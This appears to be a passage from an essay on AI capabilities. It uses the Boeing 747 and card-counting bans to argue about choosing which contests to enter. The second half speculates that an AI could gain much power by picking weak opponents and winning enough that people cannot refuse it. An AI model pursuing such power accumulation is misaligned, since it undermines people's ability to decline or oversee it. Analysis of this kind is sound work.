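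Companies sometimes find they have been competing on the wrong thing. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells the story of airliners, which had become faster for so many years that people expected the trend to continue. In the 1960s Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the slower 747 was a sideline. Boeing never finished the supersonic plane, but the 747 carried passengers for decades because it was large and its seats were cheap.

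The ten cases provide little evidence about how well people choose which contests to enter, because researchers have to fix a task before they can score performance at it. This choice may have its own ceiling, since it depends on forecasts about rivals and markets. If people are far below that ceiling, an AI could gain a lot of power without being much better than people at any familiar task.

Opponents can respond by refusing to play or by changing the rules. Casinos ban people who count cards at blackjack, and few professionals would keep playing Libratus for their own money. An AI that did well by choosing weak opponents would run out of them as people learned to avoid it, unless it had already won so much that they could not refuse.
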